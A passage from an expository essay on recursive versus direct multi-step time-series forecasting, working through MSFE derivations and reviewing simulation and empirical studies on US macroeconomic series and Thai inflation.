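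A forecaster who fits an AR(1) to this series gets a one-month slope of 0.5. The recursive strategy squares it and uses a two-month coefficient of 0.25. The direct strategy regresses $y_{t+2}$ on $y_t$ and, with unlimited data, finds the correct coefficient of 0. For any forecast $c\,y_T$ of a series with variance $\gamma_0$, the two-month MSFE is

$$\gamma_0\,(1 - 2c\rho_2 + c^2) = \gamma_0\left[(1-\rho_2^2) + (c-\rho_2)^2\right].$$

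The recursive forecast therefore has an excess MSFE of $0.25^2$, or 6.25 percent of the series variance. Chevillon's survey gives a formula of Bhansali's in which the excess for a moving average of this kind is $\rho_1^4$. This is at most 6.25 percent, since $\rho_1$ cannot exceed 0.5 in such a series. The excess falls to 1.6 percent at three months and 0.02 percent at six because the recursive coefficient shrinks towards zero.

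Findley's 1983 work includes a case where no choice of slope lets a one-lag recursive model produce the best two-month forecast. If the correlation between months two apart is negative, the best two-month coefficient is negative too, but the recursive model uses the square of its one-month slope, which cannot be negative. Findley also chose the number of lags separately for each horizon and tested this method on two textbook series, a chemical process temperature and sunspot counts. The average MSFE gain was about 4 percent for the temperature series at horizons 5 and 10. For sunspots it was 2.6 percent at horizon 5 and 10.6 percent at horizon 10.

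There is another remedy for misspecification, which is to give the recursive model more lags. For the moving average above, an autoregression with $p$ lags has a two-month excess MSFE of

$$\frac{p}{2(p+1)^3}$$

as a fraction of the series variance. That is 6.25 percent with one lag, 1.6 percent with four and 0.3 percent with twelve. A simulation by Stoica and Nehorai, which Chevillon describes, shows the same pattern. They generated samples of 200 observations from a process with two autoregressive and two moving-average terms. Choosing an AR(1)'s coefficient to minimise multi-step errors improved its forecasts at horizons 2 and 4, but did not help an AR(6). So the first premise may be true and still matter little, if the recursive model has enough lags to make its misspecification small. The extra lags do have to be estimated, which adds noise of its own.

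### The cost of direct estimation

Now suppose the AR(1) is correct, so that $y_{t+1} = \phi y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$. Both strategies then estimate $\phi^2$, and there is no misspecification to correct.

With $T$ observations, the estimated one-month slope has a sampling variance of about $(1-\phi^2)/T$. Squaring a slope near $\phi$ multiplies a small error by $2\phi$, so the variance of the recursive two-month coefficient is

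$$\text{Var}(\hat\phi^2) \approx \frac{4\phi^2(1-\phi^2)}{T}.$$

The direct regression is

$$y_{t+2} = \phi^2 y_t + u_{t+2}, \qquad u_{t+2} = \varepsilon_{t+2} + \phi\,\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

Its errors overlap, since $u_{t+2}$ and $u_{t+3}$ both contain $\varepsilon_{t+2}$. The error in the slope is $\sum y_t u_{t+2} / \sum y_t^2$. Each term in the numerator has variance $(1+\phi^2)\sigma^2\gamma_0$ and a covariance of $\phi^2\sigma^2\gamma_0$ with the term on either side, which makes $(1+3\phi^2)\sigma^2\gamma_0$ per observation. Dividing by $T\gamma_0^2$, and using $\sigma^2/\gamma_0 = 1-\phi^2$, gives

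$$\text{Var}(\hat\beta_2) \approx \frac{(1-\phi^2)(1+3\phi^2)}{T}.$$

The ratio of the two variances is $(1+3\phi^2)/4\phi^2$, which is 1.75 at $\phi=0.5$ and 1.14 at $\phi=0.8$. At $\phi=0.5$, the direct forecaster needs 175 observations to match the recursive forecaster's precision with 100. But with 100 observations, estimation error adds only 0.75 percent of the series variance to the recursive MSFE and 1.31 percent to the direct one.

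The gap widens with the horizon. For $\phi = 0.8$, the same large-sample calculation gives a ratio of 1.35 at three months, 2.5 at six and 11.6 at twelve. By month twelve the true coefficient is only 0.07. The recursive forecast gets close to this value almost automatically because it raises a number below one to the twelfth power, while the direct regression estimates a very weak relation from heavily overlapping data.

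Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2010), in *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, propose a way for the direct forecaster to correct for the overlap in the errors. For a two-month horizon, they split the data into odd and even months, so that the errors within each half no longer overlap. They then estimate the two regressions jointly, with the same coefficients and an allowance for the correlation between the halves. They call this SURE estimation, for seemingly unrelated regression equations. But they also point out that if the one-step model is correct, a direct forecaster who imposed every restriction it implies would recover the one-step estimates, so the fully efficient direct forecast would be the recursive one.

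### Where the ranking flips

In the AR(1) example the ranking never flips, because the recursive coefficient is both correct on average in large samples and more precise. In the moving-average example the direct forecast must win eventually, and one can work out when. Treat the sample used for estimation as independent of the value the forecast starts from, leave out the intercept, and ignore terms that shrink faster than $1/T$. As a fraction of the series variance, the excess MSFE is then

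$$\text{recursive: } 0.0625 + \frac{0.5}{T}, \qquad \text{direct: } \frac{1.5}{T}.$$

By this approximation, the recursive and direct forecasts are equally accurate at $T = 16$. The approximation is rough for a sample this small, but with several decades of monthly data the direct forecast is clearly better. The result differs for weaker moving averages, $y_t = \varepsilon_t + \theta\varepsilon_{t-1}$ with $\theta$ below one.

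| First autocorrelation | Excess recursive MSFE with unlimited data | Observations needed before direct wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.25% | about 16 |
| 0.4 | 2.56% | about 34 |
| 0.3 | 0.81% | about 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.16% | about 550 |

In the last row, the AR(1) is still misspecified and the theorem still holds, but a forecaster with 45 years of monthly data would do slightly better with the strategy the theorem doesn't favor. The choice matters little in that row because the two forecasts barely differ.

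The theoretical papers mostly establish what happens at one end of this range or the other. Ing (2003) gives the clearest dividing line, for a true process that is an autoregression with $p$ lags and a fitted model with $k$ lags. In large samples, the recursive forecast has the lower MSFE if $k$ is at least $p$, and the direct forecast does if $k$ is below $p$. Bhansali (1996) considers a true process with infinitely many lags, so every $k$ is too small. According to Marcellino and colleagues, Bhansali shows that a direct forecast can then reach an accuracy bound that no recursive forecast can, if the forecaster chooses the lags by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which weighs fit against the number of coefficients. In practice, direct forecasts may fall well short of that bound. In a later simulation by Bhansali, with an AR(9) and samples of 99 observations, a similar criterion often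 selected no lags for the direct model, and Bhansali concluded that the exercise did not favour direct estimation.

Weiss (1991) studied the variant that keeps the one-step model but picks its coefficients to minimise multi-step errors. Weiss proved that, even if the model is wrong, these coefficients converge to those that give the model its lowest possible multi-step MSFE. In simulations with 100 observations and several kinds of misspecification, though, the method helped only when the process was close to a random walk or the model left out a lag of an outside predictor.

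### Why more data may not settle it

These results keep the misspecification fixed as the sample grows, so the direct forecast eventually wins if the model is wrong at all. This assumption poorly describes the situation of a forecaster with 300 observations who does not know whether the model is slightly or badly wrong. *VAR forecasting under misspecification* (Schorfheide, 2005) instead lets the misspecification shrink at the rate $1/\sqrt{T}$ as the sample size $T$ grows. Its squared effect and the sampling variance then both shrink at the rate $1/T$, so neither dominates even in large samples.

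The AR(1) formulas show what this implies. The direct two-month coefficient has an extra sampling variance of $(1-\phi^2)^2/T$. The direct forecast therefore wins only if misspecification moves the recursive coefficient away from its best value by more than

$$\frac{1-\phi^2}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

At $\phi = 0.5$ this threshold is 0.075 with 100 observations and 0.0375 with 400. Estimating both coefficients and comparing them, the obvious check, cannot reliably detect misspecification this small at any sample size. For a nearly correct model, the standard error of the difference between the estimates is also $(1-\phi^2)/\sqrt{T}$, so the misspecification at which the two strategies break even is always one standard error.

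González-Casasús and Schorfheide (2025), in *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs*, reach the same conclusion for VARs in general. The direct estimator converges to the model's best available coefficients but has a larger variance, and any estimate of which strategy forecasts better stays noisy even in the limit. They still consider such an estimate useful. Their criterion adds a penalty for estimation noise to the in-sample $h$-step error, which makes the estimated difference in forecast accuracy between the two strategies correct on average. They also use it to choose the number of lags and how strongly to pull the coefficients towards preset values. In their simulations, choosing by this criterion gave forecasts nearly as accurate as those from the better strategy.

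The same paper applies a related criterion to 200 VARs built from FRED-QD to estimate how variables respond to a shock over time. Economists call the direct strategy for this task *local projection*. The criterion selected the direct estimate in 60 to 85 percent of samples, depending on the horizon, so the choice varies even between datasets drawn from one economy. This result is about shock responses, not forecasts. A shock response uses only the coefficients on the first lag, while a forecast uses those on every lag. Gonzalez Casasus (2026) presents the framework in a conference poster that also uses the data to choose the estimator.

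### Trends and structural breaks

So far the series have been stationary, meaning they keep returning to a fixed average. In such series both the recursive and the direct coefficients usually go to zero as the horizon grows, so a direct regression has less and less to correct. If shocks have permanent effects, the coefficients stay near one, and misspecification can still make forecasts worse at long horizons.

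Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Multi-Step Estimation for Forecasting*, identify a case where this happens. The series is a random walk whose shocks partly reverse in the following month:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t + \theta\,\varepsilon_{t-1}, \qquad \theta < 0.$$

The forecaster ignores the reversal and estimates the slope on $y_{t-1}$ instead of fixing it at one. The reversal pulls the estimate below one, and the recursion then compounds the mistake. In the large-sample formulas in Chevillon's survey, the resulting downward pull on the $h$-step coefficient is proportional to

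$$\text{recursive: } \frac{h\,\theta}{(1+\theta)^2}, \qquad \text{direct: } \frac{\theta}{(1+\theta)^2}.$$

At twelve months the error in the recursive coefficient is twelve times as large. The direct term depends heavily on the sign of $\theta$. It is −2 when $\theta = -0.5$ but only 0.22 when $\theta = +0.5$. Clements and Hendry note that other solutions exist. For example, taking first differences, as forecasters usually do, removes the problem by fixing the slope at one.

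Hendry and Chevillon conclude in *Non-Parametric Direct Multi-step Estimation for Forecasting Economic Processes* that direct estimation improves forecasts in finite samples only when the model is misspecified and the series is non-stationary. This seems too strong as a universal rule, since the direct forecast needs at most a few dozen observations to do better on the stationary moving average above. The rule is a better guide at long horizons, where the gains in that example disappear. The paper also finds that iteration may not be preferable in large samples even when the model is correct. According to Chevillon, this applies to stationary series with a positive slope and an intercept, when the direct estimator allows for overlapping errors and the horizon becomes long. This is hard to reconcile with Ing's result, which holds the horizon fixed.

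Minimising multi-step errors can also help when a series is close to non-stationary. Tiao and Tsay (1994) simulated *long-memory* processes, whose autocorrelations die out much more slowly than an autoregression's, and forecast them using a model with one autoregressive and one moving-average term. Choosing the coefficients to minimise multi-step errors barely helped when the memory was moderate. When the process was nearly non-stationary, the gain in MSFE was about 6 percent at 4 steps, 13 percent at 10 and 57 percent at 50. This advantage grows with the horizon, the opposite of the moving-average case. *Robustness of Multistep Forecasts and Predictive Regressions at Intermediate and Long Horizons* similarly finds that, for series with a slope close to one, direct projections over intermediate and long horizons are robust when the forecaster gets the serial correlation of the errors wrong.

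A shift in the average has a similar effect. If inflation averages 6 percent in one decade and 2 percent in the next, a model with one constant average will have errors of the same sign for years. *Multi-Step Forecasting in the Presence of Location Shifts* (Chevillon, 2008) relates the accuracy of the two strategies after such a shift to the forecast horizon and the amount of data accumulated since the shift.

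### A simulation designed to favour direct forecasts

Pesaran and colleagues tested how much misspecification it takes for the direct strategy to win. They simulated a target variable and a few common factors, each of which the forecaster must extract from 30 observed series. In their first design, where every factor helps predict the target one month ahead, the recursive strategy won at every horizon and sample size.

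The second design puts one-step models at a disadvantage. The target depends on last month's value of factor 1, which depends on last month's factor 2, which in turn depends on last month's factor 3, the most persistent factor. Factors 2 and 3 don't help predict the target one month ahead, so a forecaster who selects variables by one-step fit will tend to drop them, even though they help at longer horizons. The table below shows the MSFE of the direct factor model divided by that of the recursive one for a highly predictable target, with variables selected by AIC in both models.

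| Observations | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.26 |
| 120 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| 240 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

The direct strategy does better than the recursive one at three months, by 10 percent with the longest sample. It loses that advantage by six months, and with 60 observations it is 26 percent worse at 24 months. SURE estimation recovers some of the loss, closing about a third of the gap at six months with 60 observations. When the target was harder to predict, which the paper considers closer to real macroeconomic data, the recursive model had the lower MSFE in all twelve combinations of horizon and sample size. Pesaran and colleagues conclude that misspecification has to be "quite large" before direct forecasts do better.

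The simulation may slightly favor the recursive strategy, because the true process is stable throughout, with no breaks or near-random walks. But the process was also built specifically to mislead one-step selection, which makes it a severe test, and the recursive strategy failed only at the shortest multi-step horizon.

### Nonlinear models

The theorem behind the second premise depends on linearity. Iterating a linear model gives another linear function of the same lags, but iterating a network puts one network inside another. A direct network with the same number of hidden units may be unable to represent the resulting function. So even with unlimited data, a direct network of fixed size could do worse than a recursive one, although the recursive network has the plug-in bias.

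Ben Taieb and Atiya (2016), in *A Bias and Variance Analysis for Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Forecasting*, split the mean squared error at each horizon into three parts:

$$\text{MSE}_h = N_h + B_h + V_h.$$

The noise $N_h$ comes from future shocks and is the same for every strategy. The squared bias $B_h$ measures how far the forecast, averaged over all possible samples, lies from the best possible forecast. The variance $V_h$ measures how much the forecast changes from one sample to another. Both a model too rigid to represent the best forecast and a finite sample can cause bias, the latter because it can push the estimates in one direction on average.

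They then expand the two-step forecast. Let the true one-step function be $f$ with shock variance $\sigma^2$. The fitted function $m$ differs from $f$ by a systematic error $\delta$ and a random sampling error with standard deviation $\eta$. The best two-step forecast is approximately $f(f(y_T)) + \tfrac12\sigma^2 f''$. With subscript 1 for errors at today's value and 2 for errors at the one-step forecast, the bias of the recursive forecast is approximately

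$$\delta_2 + \delta_1 m' + \tfrac12\delta_1^2 m'' + \tfrac12\eta_1^2 m'' - \tfrac12\sigma^2 f''.$$

The recursive forecast's variance is approximately $\eta_2^2 + (\eta_1 m')^2$, plus terms for curvature and for the correlation between the two sampling errors. The direct forecast has only one systematic error and one sampling error, both from its two-step model.

With unlimited data and a flexible model, all the $\delta$ and $\eta$ terms vanish. The direct forecast then has no bias, but the recursive forecast keeps the plug-in bias, $-\tfrac12\sigma^2 f''$. With limited data, a steep fitted function (large $m'$) magnifies first-step errors, and a sharply curved one (large $m''$) turns sampling noise into bias. If the fitted curve bends the same way as the true one, the term $\tfrac12\eta_1^2 m''$ has the opposite sign to the plug-in bias and cancels part of it. When the two curvatures are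 equal and $\eta_1^2$ is a tenth of $\sigma^2$, it cancels a tenth. High variance therefore doesn't always make the bias worse, contrary to Ben Taieb and Atiya's interpretation.

The danger for direct networks is the amount of data per weight. Ben Taieb and Atiya measure this by the number of residuals per parameter. For a network with $p$ lags and $u$ hidden units that predicts only horizon $h$, it is

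$$\frac{T-p-h+1}{(p+1)u+u+1}.$$

With 240 monthly observations, twelve lags and five hidden units, a direct network for the twelve-month horizon has 217 residuals for 71 parameters, or 3.1 per parameter. A one-step network of the same size has 3.2, so losing eleven observations makes little difference here. A joint network for all twelve horizons has $12\times217$ residuals for 137 parameters, or 19 per parameter. The last ratio overstates the joint network's advantage, because errors at neighbouring horizons are correlated and twelve times as many residuals therefore contain less than twelve times the information.

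Their simulations used three processes: a linear AR(6) fitted to the annual sunspot series, a small neural network fitted to the same series, and an autoregression that shifts smoothly between two regimes. For each process they generated 2,000 training series of 50, 100 and 400 observations, and measured bias and variance on 2,000 test cases at horizons extending to at least 10. The forecasting models were nearest neighbours, which averages the outcomes that followed similar past episodes, and neural networks with up to five hidden units. They chose the number of lags and hidden units by cross-validation, which tests each setting on data held back from fitting.

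The recursive strategy was erratic and usually had the highest variance, whereas in linear theory the direct estimator is noisier. The results for networks explain much of this apparent contradiction. On the linear and network processes, where a network can represent the true one-step function, recursive networks did well and direct networks had high variance. Ing's distinction between correct and misspecified models therefore roughly carries over to networks. The direct strategy improved relative to the others as the series got longer, and at 400 observations (about 33 years of monthly data or 100 years of quarterly data) it generally had the lowest bias.

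Joint networks had low variance but a large bias at short horizons. Training minimises the average error over all horizons, and the larger errors at distant horizons dominate that average, so training does less to reduce the errors at near ones. Ben Taieb and Atiya therefore recommend a compromise that trains each horizon's model on the adjacent horizons too, so the model for month six also learns from months five and seven. It performed well on both bias and variance in most of their conditions. But none of the three processes has a trend, a break or an outside predictor, so the simulations don't cover the situations where the linear theory predicts the largest gains from direct forecasts.

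## Evidence from linear models on macroeconomic series

In theory, the better strategy depends on how badly one-step models misrepresent real series, but few people had checked this before the mid-2000s. The largest comparison Marcellino and colleagues knew of was Kang's, which covered nine US series. Kang concluded that the direct method "may or may not improve forecast accuracy". The published version of Marcellino and colleagues' own study, from 2006, covers 170 US series.

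### The test on 170 US series

Most of the series run monthly from 1959 to 2002. There are 38 on income, output and sales, 27 on employment, 37 on construction, inventories and orders, 33 on interest rates and asset prices, and 35 on prices, wages and money. Marcellino and colleagues used autoregressions to forecast the level of each series 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. They dropped extreme observations so that a few months would not dominate the results.

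They set the number of lags in four ways: fixed at four, fixed at twelve, chosen by AIC, or chosen by the Bayes information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra coefficients more heavily than AIC and so tends to give shorter models. When using AIC or BIC, they chose between zero and twelve lags again at every forecast date, based on one-month-ahead fit for the recursive model and fit over the forecast horizon for the direct model.

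The table shows the direct MSFE divided by the recursive MSFE, averaged over all 170 series. Values above 1 mean that the recursive forecasts were more accurate.

| Lag rule | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four lags | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Twelve lags | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| BIC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| AIC | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.09 |

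Up to a year ahead, the two strategies are within 3 percent of each other on average. At two years, the recursive strategy is more accurate under every lag rule. Individual series vary much more than the averages. With four lags at two years, a tenth of the series had a ratio below 0.85 and another tenth had a ratio above 1.23.

Marcellino and colleagues also ranked all eight combinations of strategy and lag rule for each series. A recursive method ranked first for 70 percent of the series at the three-month horizon, 75 percent at six months, 79 percent at twelve and 81 percent at twenty-four. Recursive forecasts with lags chosen by AIC had the lowest average error at every horizon, sometimes tied with another combination.

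The direct regression's larger estimation error explains this pattern well. That error grows with the horizon and the number of lags, while adding lags leaves less misspecification to correct. As a check, Marcellino and colleagues split the test period in half. The direct forecasts did slightly better in the second half, when both strategies had more data for estimation.

### Could the gaps be chance?

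A mean ratio of 0.99 might reflect luck. To find out, Marcellino and colleagues simulated economies in which the recursive model is correct, using a *parametric bootstrap*:

1. Fit an autoregression to each series over the whole sample and keep the residuals.
2. Fit four common factors to the residuals, so that simulated shocks hit many series at once, as real ones do. Do this separately for the years before and after the end of 1982, because the economy became less volatile at about that time.
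3. Simulate all 170 series and make both kinds of forecast for each.
4. Repeat this 200 times and count how often the mean ratio falls below the one in the real data.

This fraction is the p-value, and a small p-value means that the direct forecasts did better than they would if the recursive model were correct. For four lags at a three-month horizon, the p-value is below 0.005 because none of the 200 simulations gave a mean as low as the actual 0.99. The four-lag models are therefore misspecified, but correcting them gains only 1 percent.

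At the twelve-month horizon, the mean ratio is 1.00, so the two strategies appear equally accurate on average, but the p-value is again below 0.005. If the four-lag model had been correct, the recursive strategy would have been more accurate. Misspecification reduced its accuracy by about as much as estimation error reduced that of the direct regression. With twelve lags, the p-value of the mean is above 0.995 at every horizon, so the test gives no evidence that the longer models were misspecified.

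### Prices, wages and money

For the 135 series outside the prices, wages and money group, no lag rule gives a mean ratio below 1.00 at any horizon. The results are very different for the 35 series in that group.

| Lag rule | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four lags | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Twelve lags | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| BIC | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
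| AIC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The direct strategy is clearly more accurate with short lags, but its advantage disappears with twelve. To find out why, Marcellino and colleagues took the eight price and wage series where direct forecasts had helped most and fitted each with a model of inflation that had two autoregressive terms and one moving-average term. The autoregressive coefficients add up to between 0.89 and 1.00, so inflation is very persistent. The moving-average coefficients are large, between 0.50 and 0.94, and work in the opposite direction, so much of each month's shock reverses in the next. This is close to the case that Clements and Hendry identified, a random walk whose shocks partly reverse.

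An example with similar numbers shows why short lags fail. Let inflation, measured from its average, follow

$$\pi_{t+1} = 0.98\,\pi_t + \varepsilon_{t+1} - 0.8\,\varepsilon_t.$$

The correlation between inflation in neighbouring months is 0.54, and between months a year apart it is still 0.43. A recursive model with one lag multiplies inflation's current deviation from its average by 0.54 twelve times, which leaves 0.0006 of the deviation, so it predicts that inflation will be back at its average within the year. A direct regression with one lag uses the correct twelve-month multiplier, 0.43.

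The recursive model needs enough lags to distinguish temporary changes from lasting ones. In the best one-month forecast for this process, each lag has 0.8 times the weight of the one before. The first four lags carry 59 percent of the total weight and the first twelve 93 percent, so using twelve lags removes most of the error caused by including too few.

For this group, the number of lags mattered more than the strategy. At twelve months, switching from recursive to direct forecasts with four lags cut the average MSFE by 13 percent, while keeping the recursive strategy and increasing the lags from four to twelve cut it by 20 percent. Direct forecasts with twelve lags had an average MSFE 21 percent below that of recursive forecasts with four. Marcellino and colleagues also checked changes in inflation, differencing prices twice, and again found almost no difference between the strategies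 at twelve lags.

In the AIC row, the mean ratio of 0.96 at twelve months does not by itself show that direct forecasting is better, because all 200 simulations produced a lower ratio even though the recursive model was correct in every one. AIC sometimes picks too few lags, which may explain how direct forecasts can be more accurate when a recursive model with more lags would be correct.

### More variables, less data

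Marcellino and colleagues then added a second predictor. Their 170 series form 28,730 ordered pairs, too many to run, so they drew 2,000 pairs, 200 from each combination of two different groups, and forecast both members of each pair. The ranking stayed the same, and at long horizons the direct strategy did even worse relative to the recursive one. With twelve lags at 24 months, the mean ratio was 1.16, against 1.10 for the models with one variable. A direct regression with twelve lags of two variables has 25 coefficients, so one would expect this extra loss from estimation error.

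Pesaran and colleagues used the same 170 series but estimated every model on a fixed window of either the latest ten or the latest twenty years, which isolates the effect of sample size. With AIC and ten years of data, the direct forecasts' average MSFE was 8 percent higher than the recursive forecasts' at twelve months and 21 percent higher at twenty-four. With twenty years of data, these gaps shrank to 4 and 9 percent, and the gaps at three and six months nearly disappeared.

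With BIC, the ranking reversed when the sample was extended to twenty years, and the direct forecasts had a lower average MSFE than the recursive ones at every horizon, by 6 percent at 24 months. The likely cause is again the short lags in the models for prices and wages. For these series, the squared average error of the recursive BIC forecasts was about twice that of the direct ones at 24 months.

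Pesaran and colleagues also added five common factors to the models, one extracted from each group of series. The recursive strategy has to forecast these factors too. Even so, with ten years of data, the recursive factor models beat the recursive AIC autoregression for 64 percent of the series three months ahead and 49 percent twenty-four months ahead. With twenty years of data, the shares were 66 and 60 percent.

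The recursive factor model did badly on prices, wages and money. With twenty years of data at the 24-month horizon, its squared average error was 1.24 times the total mean squared forecast error of the benchmark, a recursive autoregression estimated on ten years of data. The ratio for the direct factor model was 0.25. The factor models could use at most two lags, so this is probably a more severe form of the short-lag problem. In the other 135 series, direct estimation did not reduce bias as it is supposed to. The direct factor model's ratio was 0.22, against 0.14 for the recursive one.

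### The Great Moderation

All the results so far use data ending in 2002, and at least some of the estimation samples include the high inflation of the 1970s. The US economy became much steadier from about 1984, a change known as the Great Moderation. McCracken and McGillicuddy (2017), in *An Empirical Investigation of Direct and Iterated Multistep Conditional Forecasts*, tested whether the earlier ranking still held after this change.

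Their main exercise uses conditional forecasts. They give each model the actual future path of one variable and ask it for another, which makes the extra variable a perfectly known feature. The recursive version starts from an ordinary VAR forecast and corrects it for what the VAR got wrong about the known variable $x$:

$$\hat y^{\,c}_{T+h|T} = \hat y_{T+h|T} + \sum_{i=1}^{h}\gamma_i\,\big(x_{T+i} - \hat x_{T+i|T}\big).$$

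The weights $\gamma_i$ come from the VAR's coefficients and the correlations between its shocks. For example, if interest rates turn out higher than the VAR predicted, the correction moves the inflation forecast by the amount the VAR implies for such a surprise. The direct version is a single regression of the target on lags of both variables and on the whole path of $x$ over the horizon. At a horizon of 24 months, including the path adds 24 coefficients.

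McCracken and McGillicuddy took 121 series from FRED-MD and drew 2,000 pairs in the same way as Marcellino and colleagues. They first repeated the earlier test with ordinary, unconditional forecasts. With twelve lags, their mean ratios at the four horizons were 1.01, 1.04, 1.07 and 1.15. Marcellino and colleagues had found 1.02, 1.04, 1.07 and 1.16, so neither the revised data nor the smaller set of series made much difference.

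They then changed the period. The table gives mean ratios, again direct divided by recursive, at 24 months with twelve lags. "Nominal" means prices, wages, money and credit.

| | Data from 1959, forecasts for 1979–2002 | Data from 1959, forecasts for 2003–2016 | Data from 1984, forecasts for 2003–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variables, conditional | 1.18 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| All variables, unconditional | 1.15 | 1.02 | 0.87 |
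| Nominal, conditional | 1.09 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Nominal, unconditional | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

The direct strategy improves from left to right in every row. For nominal variables, it ends up well ahead of the recursive strategy even with twelve lags, which had removed its advantage in the older data. The three-month results barely changed, and both nominal ratios in the last column are 0.99.

The same shift appears in 150 three-variable systems, each with one real, one nominal and one financial variable, which resemble the VARs that central banks use. With twelve lags and a 24-month horizon, the mean ratio for conditional forecasts of nominal variables fell from 1.12 in the oldest sample to 0.61 in the newest. For real variables such as employment and industrial production, it fell from 1.48 to 1.01, so the recursive strategy went from much more accurate than the direct strategy to about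 equally accurate. When BIC chose the lags, the ratio for nominal variables was even lower, at 0.33, but this is partly because BIC often picked only two lags for the VARs, which made their forecasts worse.

The direct strategy did relatively better with the shorter sample, so a longer sample cannot explain these results. At the start of the test, models estimated on data starting in 1984 had 19 years of data, compared with 44 years for those estimated on data starting in 1959.

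### Why did the ranking change?

McCracken and McGillicuddy tried two explanations. If VARs had become more misspecified after 1984, direct forecasts should have gained. They ran three tests on the forecast errors of the three-variable systems:

- whether the errors averaged zero;
- whether they were unrelated to the forecast itself, a property called *efficiency*;
- whether knowing the other variable's path reduced the errors by as much as the VAR implied.

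Most of the evidence went against misspecification as an explanation for the change. With four lags, the third test rejected the VAR in 29 to 35 percent of cases in the older sample, depending on the horizon, but in only 7 to 15 percent in the newer one. McCracken and McGillicuddy conclude that misspecification does not obviously explain the change. This conclusion may be slightly hasty, because the newer test period is ten years shorter and such tests detect less in short samples. In two-lag models of nominal variables, the most important case, the efficiency test's rejection rate at three months however rose from 9 percent to 97 percent.

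McCracken and McGillicuddy's other explanation is that direct models are simpler. Many variables became harder to predict after 1984, and a model with fewer coefficients may do better in those conditions. They compared BIC for each model in 1959–1983 and 1984–2008, using four lags. For real variables at twelve months, the direct model's BIC improved relative to the VAR's in 86 percent of cases. For nominal variables the share was about 70 percent at 24 months, while at three months the fit of most direct models got worse. That matches the horizons at which nominal forecasts improved. But nominal variables had the largest gains in accuracy, even though the direct model's BIC improved most often for real variables. The comparison is also loose, since a VAR's BIC covers all three of its equations and a direct model's covers only the equation for its target. They claim only "some evidence" for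 this explanation.

Their treatment of prices suggests another possibility, which they do not test. They difference almost all prices and wages twice, so their models predict changes in inflation. Suppose inflation after 1984 fluctuated around a fixed average because of an independent shock each month. Its change would be $\varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_{t-1}$, a shock followed by a complete reversal, and no finite number of lags captures this fully.

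With four lags and unlimited data, a direct forecast would set future inflation equal to its average over the last five months. The recursive forecast would start from the same average but repeatedly mix it with the most recent months. By month twelve, it would put a third of the weight on the latest month and 7 percent on the oldest, and these uneven weights would make it noisier. For the price level a year ahead, the direct MSFE would be 0.89 times the recursive one.

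Actual inflation is more persistent than this, so the calculation shows only that the mechanism could be large enough to matter. In Marcellino and colleagues' data, differencing twice did not favour direct forecasts when the models used twelve lags. This result is consistent with the mechanism if inflation wandered more before 1984 than after, but does not confirm it.

### From averages to a single series

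These studies provide much less evidence about any single series, which is what a central bank forecasting inflation needs. In the newest sample, direct forecasts of nominal variables with twelve lags had a mean ratio of 0.69 at 24 months. When McCracken and McGillicuddy tested each comparison separately at the 5 percent level, the direct forecast was significantly better in 8.6 percent of them and the recursive forecast in 0.6 percent. The period 2003–2016 contains only seven non-overlapping 24-month stretches, so even a large gap is hard to distinguish from chance.

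Pesaran and colleagues ran similar tests on the older data. Their benchmark, the recursive AIC autoregression, was significantly better than other one-variable methods for roughly 5 to 15 percent of series at three and six months, and for 10 to 20 percent at longer horizons. It was significantly worse for far fewer series. The recursive strategy was therefore a sensible default for that period, though for most series the differences between methods were not statistically significant.

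Many of the gaps are also too small to notice in practice. In the 2006 study, the relative MSFE at twelve months with twelve lags was 1.03, which means an RMSFE about 1.5 percent higher. Changing the number of lags or the period often affected the results by more than that.

### A recent test on Thai inflation

In the last two years, researchers have moved towards models with hundreds of predictors. Taveeapiradeecharoen and Aunsri (2025), in *Forecasting in small open emerging economies*, forecast Thai inflation with more than 450 domestic and international indicators, including Google searches for the price of eggs. The RMSFEs of five of their six models appear below. The shrinkage regression is a Bayesian method that pulls most coefficients close to zero and leaves a few large.

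| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, two lags (direct) | 2.03 | 2.15 | 2.28 | 2.65 |
| Shrinkage regression (direct) | 1.80 | 2.08 | 2.31 | 2.07 |
| Factor regression (direct) | 1.83 | 2.00 | 2.19 | 2.45 |
| Factor VAR (recursive) | 0.71 | 1.35 | 1.83 | 2.61 |
| Dynamic factor model (recursive) | 2.26 | 2.21 | 2.26 | 2.33 |

The sixth model, a direct one built from regression trees, did worst at every horizon. A recursive model did best up to six months and a direct one did best at twelve, but this is only weak evidence for direct forecasts at long horizons because the models differ in much more than strategy. The factor regression and the factor VAR are the most closely matched pair, yet the gap between them is widest at one month, where the two strategies coincide because there is nothing to iterate. Something else must cause that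 gap, perhaps the lags or the way each model uses the factors, and it could affect the longer horizons too. At twelve months the recursive dynamic factor model also beats the direct factor regression.

Taveeapiradeecharoen and Aunsri present their results as agreeing with earlier work. They say McCracken and McGillicuddy showed that direct forecasts tend to do better at longer horizons, while recursive forecasts do reasonably well only at very short ones. But the original results for the older sample differ. In the abstract of the journal version, McCracken and McGillicuddy (2019) write that over comparable samples the recursive approach is typically a bit better, "with significant improvements only at longer horizons". Taveeapiradeecharoen and Aunsri's summary fits only the Great Moderation results, and mainly those for nominal variables.

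The Thai results match even that version poorly. Taveeapiradeecharoen and Aunsri write that the shrinkage forecasts improve on the autoregression much more clearly at six and twelve months than at one and three. The shrinkage regression's RMSFE is 22 percent lower than the autoregression's at twelve months, but slightly higher at six.

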